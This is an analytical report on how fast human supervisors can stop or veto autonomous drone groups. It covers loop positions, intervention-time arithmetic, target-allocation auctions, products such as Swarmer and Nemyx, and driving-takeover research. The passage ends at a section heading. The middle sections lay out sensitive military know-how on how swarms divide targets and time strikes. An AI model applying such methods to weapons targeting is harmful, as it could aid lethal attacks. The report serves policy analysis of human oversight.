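# How fast human operators can intervene in groups of autonomous weapons

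## What does it mean for a person to intervene in a group of autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human orders once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have had weapons with some of this ability for decades. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision, because the attacks they guard against leave a person too little time to respond. Newer software lets one person direct several armed unmanned vehicles at once, while the vehicles divide the work and coordinate the timing of their actions among themselves.

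A person supervising a group of autonomous weapons intervenes by changing what the group is doing, for example by cancelling an attack or recalling every drone. Sometimes the person has only seconds to do this. The time available depends partly on the kind of group, and even more on whether its weapons need permission to fire.

### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of "swarm". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, broadly define it as several robots that coordinate their actions to work towards a goal. They report that some experts would call two robots a swarm, while others require at least 40. Coordination matters more than the number of robots. The 1,218 drones that the chipmaker Intel flew in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, because an external computer commanded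 every one of them and the drones decided nothing. A Ukrainian colonel makes a similar distinction in Janes, a defence publication. He calls the mixed waves of drones and missiles that Russia launches at least once a week "combination attacks" rather than swarms.

What armies can do today is mostly more modest than the word "swarm" suggests. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform" control. One person directs many vehicles through shared software, and the vehicles may handle some events automatically, such as turning back when they meet jamming. In collectively intelligent swarming, drones would also respond to new situations as a group without being told how. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that sells coordination software, uses "swarm" only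 for something close to this. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Kryzhanivska for *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) that every member of a swarm has full information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader.

RUSI finds no use of swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer says his unit has used Swarmer's system more than 100 times. Those operations typically involved three drones, and the most that other units had launched together was eight. Ukraine buys drones by the million, so the officer's account can be true without contradicting RUSI's finding. Kupriienko also concedes that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

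"Autonomous group" is a more neutral name for several unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another under one operator, and it covers both kinds. The two kinds still differ in how an operator can intervene. With a few vehicles, an operator can give orders to one at a time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that as the number grows, human control has to shift to the group as a whole, because nobody can steer that many machines individually. Their example is the US Air Force's tests of Perdix, a set of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones work out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to assign a box of airspace instead.

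### Permission and veto

People usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. Scharre and Horowitz set out three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function, then waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene if it fails. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

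When applied to the use of force, the first two positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An in-the-loop weapon fires only if somebody acts, while an on-the-loop weapon fires unless somebody stops it. If the operator is slow to respond, distracted or cut off by a technical fault such as a dropped radio link, the in-the-loop weapon holds its fire and the on-the-loop weapon attacks.

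Some autonomous weapons need a human's permission to attack, and others do not. In a British trial that RBC-Ukraine describes, two reconnaissance drones scanned the ground ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column, and the group carried out its simulated bombing only after a human operator gave permission. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming Russian drones in mid-air, does not wait for anyone to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the Ukrainian experience, defends that choice on the grounds that waiting for approvals in a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. An operator's veto over such a weapon may also come too late to stop a mistaken first shot. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes the on-the-loop human as someone who can stop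 only *future* firing.

A single label rarely fits a whole weapon. Take the Swarmer operation that Cherevko recounts. The operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone then finds it and plots a route, and the software on the others picks the exact moment to drop their bombs. A person ordered the attack, so in one sense there was a human in the loop. Nobody approved each release, and for that function the human was on the loop at best. Cases like this give some force to DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, who argues that the concept suited simple, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness for complex ones. It seems too early to throw it out, though. Scharre and Horowitz had already insisted that calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until one specifies the task, and the loop positions work tolerably well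 if one asks about a single function at a time. (US policy, incidentally, does not demand a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out; it asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", in the wording that CNAS (2023) quotes.)

ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to legislate on the matter, describes a human as out of the loop when they cannot observe and correct the machine in sufficient time. By that standard, a stop button alone does not put a person on the loop. A person with the same weapon and button can be on the loop when the target is a minute away but out of the loop when it is three seconds away. The claim that a person supervises a weapon is therefore partly a claim about time, which can be checked by measurement.

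### The orders a person can give

There are broadly four ways to intervene.

If a weapon needs the operator's approval before it acts, the operator can refuse. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which unmanned vehicles recommend actions to a human supervisor, who can approve them, disapprove them or direct the group to collect more data. Refusal is the easiest intervention because not responding has the same effect.

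When a weapon can attack without requesting approval, the operator can veto one engagement (one use of force against one target) while everything else continues. To do so, the operator must know which vehicle is about to attack which target, and the order must reach that vehicle.

Retasking means sending a unit to a different target or area, or switching it to a different behaviour. In some designs, each robot has a library of behaviours from which the operator chooses. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the operator must then understand what the different behaviours look like from outside and be able to get the command through at the right moment.

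Finally, the operator can halt the whole group with one stop order. This ends the mission, but the operator does not have to work out which drone is misbehaving.

Coordination between drones can undermine the narrower orders. In a swarm of the kind Kupriienko describes to Kryzhanivska, if one drone fails to complete its task, the others adjust at once by approaching from other angles or redistributing the roles. This helps against enemy fire, but a veto also leaves a task incomplete, and unless the designers have provided for this, the software could assign the vetoed target to another drone. To be safe, a veto in such a group would have to remove the target from every drone's list, which is a different command from ordering one drone to break off.

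Kupriienko's view is bleaker. In Kryzhanivska's paraphrase of an interview he gave, a human can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but intervention becomes impossible with a swarm. Read literally, this would put humans out of the loop for every swarm. He probably means only that an operator can't take over one drone in a swarm and correct it by hand, since the same summary has a single operator supervising the overall mission. He also sells software whose stated purpose is to replace drone operators. Still, the claim is striking coming from a developer, and it fits the general point that the more tightly a group coordinates, the more intervention has to address all of it at once.

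All these orders pass through an interface, the screens and controls between person and machine. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that to control a system, a person must be able to see its status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). An emergency stop button provides only directability, and an operator who cannot tell what the group is doing has no good way of knowing when to press it.

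Setting limits before launch, such as a geographic boundary or an end time for the attack, is different from intervening. These limits restrict how much damage a mistake can do, but they don't help a person who has just spotted a drone turning towards the wrong vehicle inside the boundary.

### Whether there is time

Military writers describe action in combat as a decision cycle of observing, orienting (interpreting what one has observed), deciding and acting, abbreviated OODA. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has finished reacting, and ARI treats this as a central operational argument for autonomy.

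Intervention puts two such cycles in a race. The machine has observed, interpreted and decided, wrongly, and is now acting. The supervisor has to begin a new cycle from the start, about the machine's mistake, and complete it before the machine finishes. The person succeeds only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < intervention window*

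The sum on the left is the intervention time, which runs from the first sign of a wrong action to the moment a human order changes what the unit does. The intervention window on the right starts at the same sign and ends at the last moment when the action can still be stopped.

Noticing and understanding are separate terms because a person can notice something without understanding it. Puscas sets out the standard account of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, in three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Seeing a symbol change direction on a map is the first level. Realising that the symbol is an armed drone heading towards an ambulance is the second, and foreseeing that it will get there shortly is the third.

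In an invented example, a drone flying at 40 metres per second turns to attack the wrong target, 400 metres away. If the turn appears on the operator's screen immediately and the drone can break off until the instant of impact, the window for intervening is 400 ÷ 40 = 10 seconds. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the turn, 5 to understand it and 1 to decide. The order takes 0.5 seconds to reach the drone, and the drone takes another 0.5 to turn away. These steps take 8.5 seconds in total, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare.

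| Step | Duration | Time elapsed | Distance left (start: 400 m) | Distance left (start: 200 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 340 m | 140 m |
| Understand | 5 s | 6.5 s | 140 m | impact at 5 s |
| Decide | 1 s | 7.5 s | 100 m | – |
| Transmit | 0.5 s | 8 s | 80 m | – |
| Take effect | 0.5 s | 8.5 s | 60 m | – |

If the drone starts 400 metres away, the operator has 10 seconds to intervene and succeeds with 1.5 seconds to spare. At half that distance, the operator has only 5 seconds, but the intervention still takes 8.5. The drone hits while the operator is still working out what is happening, 3.5 seconds before the order would have taken effect. With these figures, the drone must start at least 340 metres away for the operator to intervene in time.

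In the second case, the order would arrive too late even if the radio and the drone's response were instantaneous, because the person needs 7.5 seconds and has only 5. In the first case, the 1.5-second margin could disappear without the operator or the drone getting any slower. If the wrong turn becomes visible only 2 seconds after the drone commits to it, the window shrinks to 8 seconds and the order arrives half a second too late.

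If the same drone had been waiting for permission, the operator would still have needed 7.5 seconds to refuse, but the drone would not have begun its attack in that time. However, a genuine target might drive away during those seconds, or an incoming missile might arrive.

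## What does onboard coordination software decide, and how does it shorten the human decision cycle?

When a drone begins to do something wrong and its supervisor has to intervene quickly, the onboard coordination software (the programs that the vehicles carry to divide work among themselves) has already made a series of decisions. It has combined the drones' camera data, sent each drone to a target, kept the flight paths apart and set the time of each attack. When every drone has its own pilot, people do all of this, mostly by talking to one another.

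Lorenz Meier, who runs a company that sells onboard coordination software, described the new division of labor in a statement Auterion (2025) released after a demonstration in Munich: "Software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions."

Whether he is right depends on the decision. Coordination software can make a human decision *faster* by giving a person the information sooner, while that person still judges the case at hand. It can make the decision *earlier*, so that a person sets a rule or a list of targets in advance and the software applies it to cases the person has not seen. Or the decision can be *absent*, with no person making it. Any of these cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it, so any of them can be called "a shorter decision cycle". But only when the decision is faster has somebody already looked at the particular target before the drone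 attacks it, which makes a large difference to a supervisor who may have to step in.

| Step | What people did before | The human decision becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a picture | Pilots watched their own video and described it to the others | Faster |
| Dividing the targets | A commander told each pilot which target to take | Absent, though someone may rank the targets earlier |
| Avoiding collisions | Planners separated the routes and pilots kept a lookout | Absent |
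| Timing the attacks | Somebody gave a countdown | Absent, or earlier if the operator sets a time |
| Replacing a lost drone | A commander sent another pilot | Absent, though someone chose the rule earlier |

Sharing information is the step that helps the operator most directly. Drones running Nemyx, Auterion's coordination software, exchange their position, status and current division of targets, according to iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together*. The sharing can extend beyond one group. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a three-week British experiment in 2026 in which a British swarm sent its data to a British server, which passed it straight on to American and Australian servers. An operator with all of this on one screen can decide sooner than one who has to listen to three pilots. But if one drone mislabels a vehicle, the whole group may have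 the wrong label.

### Dividing the targets

Suppose three drones have to attack three vehicles. These invented figures give the flight time in seconds from each drone to each vehicle.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Drone B | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| Drone C | 50 | 45 | 40 |

If every drone went for the nearest vehicle, A and B would both attack vehicle 1 and none would attack vehicle 2. A simple auction can prevent this. Each drone bids its flight time to each vehicle, and the lowest bid wins. A takes vehicle 1 with a bid of 20 seconds. C has the lowest remaining bid, 40 seconds for vehicle 3, so it takes that one. B is left with vehicle 2, 60 seconds away, for a total flight time of 120 seconds.

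The drones can do better if each one bids the time it would lose by settling for its second choice. A would lose 15 seconds by flying to vehicle 2 instead of vehicle 1 (35 − 20). B would lose 35 seconds (60 − 25), so B outbids A and wins vehicle 1. C wins vehicle 3 with a bid of 5 (45 − 40), because no other drone bids for it. A then has to bid again. The winning bids now count as prices, which A adds to its flight times:

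- vehicle 1: 20 + 35 = 55
- vehicle 2: 35 + 0 = 35
- vehicle 3: 60 + 5 = 65

Vehicle 2 is now A's best option, so A takes it. The flight times are 25, 35 and 40 seconds, for a total of 100, and no other pairing of drones and vehicles has a lower total.

Drones can run this kind of auction without an auctioneer by using consensus allocation, in which each drone keeps its own list of the winning bids and sends it to its neighbours. When a drone receives a higher bid than the one on its list, it overwrites the entry. If the overwritten bid was its own, it bids for another target. Here, A would list itself for vehicle 1 with a bid of 15, receive B's bid of 35, replace its own entry with B's and bid for vehicle 2. A small computer can do the arithmetic easily, so the speed depends mostly on how quickly messages travel around the group. If messages stop getting through before the lists match, two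 drones may attack the same vehicle.

These are the textbook methods, and weapons makers disclose less about their own. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Ukrainian system Swarmer decides each bomber's turn based on its distance from the target, remaining battery and munitions. Auterion's announcements name the function but don't give the rule.

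Some weapons divide targets without any bidding. Salvoes of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service more than 20 years ago, work down a ranking: the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, describes a similar method in Russia's V2U attack drone. Each V2U has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the queue. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. But coordination also creates a fault that a drone flying alone could not have, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it.

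The software can safely be left to decide which drone attacks which vehicle, provided that all the vehicles are legitimate targets. But if vehicle 2 turns out to be an ambulance, the supervisor has to find out that drone A is now assigned to it, or else remove it from every drone's list. The bidding also makes mistakes harder to spot, because when A correctly switches from vehicle 1 to vehicle 2, its turn looks on a map just like a drone going astray.

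### Keeping apart, arriving together and replacing losses

Armed forces use the word "deconfliction" to mean keeping drones out of each other's way, and often also keeping them off each other's targets. Avoiding collisions is the least controversial thing the software does. It requires constant small corrections, more than a person directing a dozen aircraft could make. Swarmer's drones keep their distance from one another and navigate separately, so that they don't offer the enemy one large target.

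Timing matters more to a supervisor. In the better assignment above, B would arrive after 25 seconds, A after 35 and C after 40. To strike at the same moment, B has to delay by 15 seconds and A by 5. The delay preserves the attacker's surprise, because the first explosion no longer warns the other vehicles, and it gives the supervisor 15 more seconds to call off B. However, if the attacks come one after another and the first turns out to be a mistake, the supervisor still has 10 seconds to stop A and 15 to stop C, whereas a simultaneous strike leaves no time to stop either.

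A spoken countdown also gives everyone who hears it a last chance to object. Software that picks the moment of release by itself, as Swarmer's does, removes that chance unless the designers provide another.

Replacing a lost drone can mean reassigning the others. If the enemy shoots down B just after launch, and vehicle 1 has the highest priority and vehicle 3 the lowest, the two remaining drones have to cover vehicles 1 and 2. Sending A to vehicle 1 and C to vehicle 2 takes 65 seconds of flying in total, while the other way round takes 85. So A switches from vehicle 2 to vehicle 1, C switches from vehicle 3 to vehicle 2, and vehicle 3 gets away. Both remaining drones have changed targets, so an operator who had memorised the original plan would be wrong about every aircraft.

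Both leading products have some way to replace a lost drone. Meier told the same Economist writer that Nemyx attacks targets in priority order and that another drone takes over automatically when one is lost. UNITED24 Media reports that Swarmer's drones make a similar change even when one is lost only because its battery ran out.

### What the operator still decides

Systems differ most in how specific the last human decision is. An operator may choose each target, choose an area to attack, or only switch on a weapon that attacks a whole class of targets.

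On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used Nemyx to attack three separate targets with three drones at once. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software navigated, held the formation, prevented conflicts and steered the drones through their final approach. Observers from the US armed forces attended, but the account of the test comes from the company. Auterion had already flown a larger group, of at least 20 small quadcopters, at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. According to a caption in Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, an operator there spotted four vehicles and designated the drones through the Pixel Lock feature, after which they engaged independently. The "hundreds" in the title is Meier's claim about what the design can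 support.

On this evidence, Nemyx leaves a person to choose every target, and the choice is faster than with three pilots. The launch announcement is less clear. In it, Meier says that the product identifies, prioritises and neutralises threats (Auterion, 2025). If the software also proposes and ranks the targets, the operator is approving a shortlist, which is quicker than searching the video but gives less of an independent check. iHLS adds that a commander can arm or disarm the whole swarm instantly, but none of the three company statements gives a measured time for doing so.

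Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, saves time in another way. Its first-person-view drones (small aircraft that a pilot normally flies through a video feed) fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. The human decision can take as long as before, but most of the flight is over before anyone picks a target. A Ukrainian operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. A wrong order also takes effect sooner. If the drone in the earlier example were circling 400 metres from its target, the operator would have only 10 seconds to cancel the strike, compared with minutes if the drone had been sent from several kilometres away.

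CODE, the DARPA programme in which vehicles recommend actions for a supervisor to approve or refuse, also keeps the person in the loop, as does a recent test with jets. *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability*, from the manufacturer General Atomics, describes an operator who sent one real and three simulated aircraft to investigate several contacts. Once the contacts were identified as threats, the operator gave a separate order to engage. The operator could therefore have held back either before sending the aircraft or after they had investigated.

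Accounts of Swarmer differ on what the operator decides. In DeepLearning.AI's article, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout drone's video, which would be a fast decision about a particular target. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post on a Ukrainian defence site, is closer to Cherevko's account, in which the operator designates an area and nobody approves each release. The human decision would then come earlier and concern a place. Perhaps units use the software in both ways. In either case, the bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed, so the software also decides when to stop. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) says that autonomous drones would have to make judgements such as telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one reliably, but that models able to do so remain largely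 confined to simulations and demonstrations. The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a limit meant to make the link harder to disrupt.

Before a raid begins, a person authorizes the Octopus interceptor to attack anything in a given airspace that fits the description of a Russian attack drone. No one decides on individual targets. This is easier to defend for an interceptor than for a bomber, because the interceptor's targets carry no crew.

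A similar shift is possible in attacks on ground targets. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn. This was a single aircraft rather than a group, but whoever draws such a map decides about every target inside it without having seen any of them.

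Designers can also use decisions made in advance to limit what the group does. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system that has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, so far only in simulation. A person sets the aims and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it goes ahead. In its account of its 2026 experiment, the British Army similarly says that a swarm needs clear rules about what it may and may not do before it acts. Such a check runs faster than any supervisor could, but it can catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated and wrote a rule for.

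Public accounts of several prominent government programmes leave the human role vague. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says that the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. Two industry teams supplied competing versions, one led by BlueBear, a company owned by Saab, and the other by Applied Intuition. The uses Dstl mentions are reconnaissance and surveillance. In its announcement, it says that people command the robots "as collaborative groups", but it does not specify which decisions they keep.

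The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is more ambitious because it must let one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the department's announcement of 19 November, cites a Navy official who says the programme "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and cuts the operator's workload. These claims concern software still in a competition that opened in January, and the department will publish the results only when the competition ends.

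The largest claim concerns China's Atlas. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, and one person using a separate command vehicle can reportedly control 96. In footage from the state broadcaster CCTV, Atlas identified by itself which of three similar-looking targets was the command vehicle and sent drones to hit it. If the footage shows what CCTV says it does, the operator doesn't choose the target either. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has independently verified it. Even if the footage is accurate, a staged demonstration with three targets would not show much about combat.

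### How much Ukraine uses swarms

Ukraine is the most likely source of combat evidence, but writers disagree about how widely swarms are used there. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Ukraine "now routinely deploys" AI-controlled swarms, and DeepLearning.AI's article calls them a battlefield staple. The RUSI commentary that found no use on a meaningful scale gives its author's opinion rather than the institute's, but Militarnyi similarly argues that neither Ukraine nor Russia yet uses swarms at scale and that Ukrainian deployments remain tactical.

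The reports of regular use are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because The Decoder, DeepLearning.AI, UNITED24 Media and Cherevko all draw on the same Wall Street Journal article. That article's main source is one officer, who reported more than 100 uses in his own unit. Swarmer's figures are far higher. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with his company's software, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Reaching 70,000 would take about 700 units as active as the officer's, so it seems more likely that the company counts every flight that used some part of its software, including single-drone flights.

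Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that the Shahed attack drones in Russia's mass raids reassign targets among themselves or reorganise in flight. The 117 quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, did not act as a collective either. Their coordination came from a plan that took 18 months to prepare. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses the same raid to show how much more lethal drones become with autonomy and a preprogrammed target, even if they can't communicate with one another.

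Ukrainian sources are fairly cautious about how advanced drone swarms are. Steckler notes that the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Ukrainian analysts cited by The Economist put mature swarms of tens of drones two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that let larger groups share data are hard to scale up. The same article mentions that Russian commentators reported strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front on 13 March 2026, but says only that swarms may have played a role.

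Some Ukrainian units regularly use small groups of drones under one operator, but large swarms that adapt as a collective are not yet in use. The small groups are growing slowly. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, August 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, had assigned a whole raid to a single operator because it was short of people. Combat experience so far is with groups of about three to eight drones, so it provides little evidence of how well anyone could supervise 96.

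### How much time the software saves

Meier says the goal is to shorten the chain of steps in an attack until "decision-to-impact happens faster than the enemy can react". Auterion's account of the Florida test includes neither the time from decision to impact nor a comparison with three pilots attacking the same targets.

Most of the published savings are in crew size. Swarmer's software reduces the crew of a mission from nine people to three, a planner, a navigator and an operator, and only the operator gives the orders to attack. Defense One presents this as evidence that teams work "far faster", but a smaller crew isn't necessarily faster. The saving is also smaller than "one operator, many drones" implies, because a typical Swarmer mission has three drones and so still needs one person per drone, down from three.

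The software is more likely to save time in planning. According to RUSI's commentary, planning for a small number of drones took weeks in early experiments at MIT in 2006. The commentary predicts that a mission-planning app will let one operator plan salvoes of tens of long-range drones in less time, but it gives no figure. This saving comes before launch, so it does not help anyone who has to stop a drone in flight.

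Another commentary, RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, says that this kind of control overcomes the limit of human attention. It does so largely by requiring less attention. The software removes the conversations, countdowns and assignments that used to come between choosing a target and hitting it. This leaves a supervisor less time to catch a mistake, and the supervisor is no quicker at catching one than before.

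The clearest measurements come from targeting-support software, which does not coordinate groups of weapons in flight. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, analyses imagery and helps staff find and process targets. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. With the language model Claude added to the system, the number rose to 5,000. Ukraine's Avengers platform does similar work and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate its targets and allocate the munitions.

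Averaged over 24 hours, 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17. These figures describe the output of a large organisation in which many people work in parallel, so they don't measure how long anyone spends on a single target. At 5,000 a day, giving each target five minutes of one person's attention would take more than 400 hours of work every day. The strikes themselves were slower, with the United States hitting more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

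## How quickly can one person notice a problem, understand it and decide to override the machine?

The operator in the earlier example needed 1.5 seconds to notice a drone's wrong turn, 5 seconds to understand it and 1 second to decide. Those numbers were guesses. Laboratory research suggests that the times for noticing and deciding are reasonable, but that 5 seconds to understand the problem is optimistic for anyone not already following that drone.

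### Reaction time

Simple reaction time is the delay between a signal that a person expects and a response that the person has ready, such as pressing a button when a lamp lights up. Most adults need about a quarter of a second. Choice reaction time is longer, because there are several possible signals and each calls for a different response. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick found in 1952 that it grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives:

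*RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)*

RT is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely alternatives. The constant a covers seeing the signal and moving the hand, while b is the time added by each doubling of n + 1. (The extra 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes.)

Suppose a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15, which are plausible values for a practised person at a simple console. An operator with three possible orders would need 0.2 + 0.15 × log₂ 4 = 0.5 seconds. Seven orders would take 0.65 seconds and fifteen would take 0.8. Cutting the console from fifteen orders to seven would save the operator 0.15 seconds, in which a drone at 40 metres per second flies 6 metres.

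Picking the right button therefore takes very little time. But Hick's law applies to people who already know what each signal means. An operator who sees a drone turn must first work out whether it has gone astray or just switched targets.

### Rebuilding the picture

Much of the evidence on how long this takes comes from research on self-driving cars. Their drivers face a related problem because they do something else while the car drives, then have to take over at short notice.

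Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 licensed drivers animated clips of traffic on a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat with working mirrors. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, the viewer had unlimited time to recreate its final moment by placing cars on a top-down map and marking whether each was going slower than, faster than or at the same speed as the viewer's own car. Two groups of viewers saw the same final moments at the end of clips of different lengths, so that differences in how easy the scenes were would not be mistaken for an effect of viewing time.

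Accuracy rose with viewing time, but it levelled off at different points for different kinds of information.

| What the viewer had to reproduce | Viewing time beyond which accuracy stopped improving measurably |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| How fast they were going | Still improving at 20 s |

In 23 of the 24 scenes, the group that saw the longer clip judged speeds better. Speed probably comes last because people must infer it from changes in the scene, which they can do only after they have found the cars. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Viewers first divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors, then looked mainly at the road and glanced around less often.

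The thresholds are approximate because a sample of this size can miss small improvements, and the researchers reduced it further by discarding the data of two people who had used their fingers to remember where the cars were. The experiment also mostly tested perception, the first level of situation awareness. Nobody had to say which car was dangerous or what to do about it. Viewers who felt they had had enough time did not place the cars any more accurately, so an operator who feels sure of the situation may be wrong about it.

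If the drone operator needs 7 seconds instead of 5 to understand the wrong turn, the whole intervention takes 10.5 seconds and the drone hits its target half a second before the order takes effect. If understanding takes 12 seconds, the drone would have to start 620 metres away for the operator to stop it. These figures assume that the operator starts with no knowledge of the situation, as Lu and colleagues' viewers did. An operator who had been watching that drone attentively would need less time.

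### Acting before understanding

Drivers of automated cars take back the controls much sooner than this. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. On average, drivers intervened 2.72 seconds after a warning or hazard.

The two findings are compatible because takeover time is measured only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that was the right response. In one experiment that Lu and colleagues review, drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but they took about 3 seconds to scan the mirrors, so they were ready to steer before they knew what was around them.

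Another of those experiments, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, came closer to measuring understanding. Drivers in a simulator had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, such as a pedestrian who might step out. They needed at least 8 seconds to be as good at detecting it as drivers who had been in control all along. Other simulator research in the same review found that drivers could take 20 to 40 seconds to steer normally again.

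A person can recognize that something is wrong and order a stop in perhaps 1 to 3 seconds. Such a fast response suits an order that is safe whatever the details. A more considered decision, such as vetoing one engagement while letting two others continue, requires knowing which drone is attacking what. Judging by the driving evidence, that takes at least 7 or 8 seconds. ARI wants Congress to set a five-second minimum for human decisions, which falls between these two times.

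Average response times also make people look more dependable than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average, and that the collisions come from these outliers. Response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer (correlation 0.82). If a designer gave operators only the average time they need, a large share of them would respond too late.

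Some of the drivers who responded slowly could have responded faster. Average response times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Across all the experiments, the average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. People respond faster when they can see that they have to, but a supervisor who has not yet understood the situation may not know that it is urgent.

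### Cars and weapons

It is uncertain how well these times apply to weapons. In her study of weapon interfaces, Puscas draws on the car industry, which she thinks offers significant lessons, partly because researchers have studied automation for much longer than autonomy. There are reasons to expect weapon operators to be slower, and a few to expect them to be faster.

A driver has years of practice with one kind of vehicle and looks directly at the hazard. Braking is usually sensible even if the driver can't tell what the obstacle is. A drone supervisor may be far from the scene and knows only what the interface shows. The supervisor's hardest task is often identifying who or what is there, and more viewing time may not help. Someone who watches a van for 12 seconds can see where it is going but not whether it carries wounded people. Stopping can also be a mistake, because an incoming drone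 may get through if an operator wrongly calls off the interceptor.

On the other hand, a professional supervisor can be rested, trained and free of distractions, whereas in most of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues compiled, the driver was busy with something else when they had to take over. This advantage may be small, though, because drivers with no other task still averaged 2.46 seconds, compared with 2.82 seconds for the rest.

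Timings of weapon operators would be better evidence than any of this, but published ones are hard to find. The recent experiment on military cadets described below gave everyone a fixed time to answer, so it measured what they decided, not how long they needed. For now, the driving figures are a rough guide to the human part of the intervention time, and they probably underestimate it when the operator has to identify a target.

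### Long hours of watching

Participants in a takeover experiment know that something will probably happen within the hour, but a person supervising autonomous weapons may watch for much longer without seeing an error.

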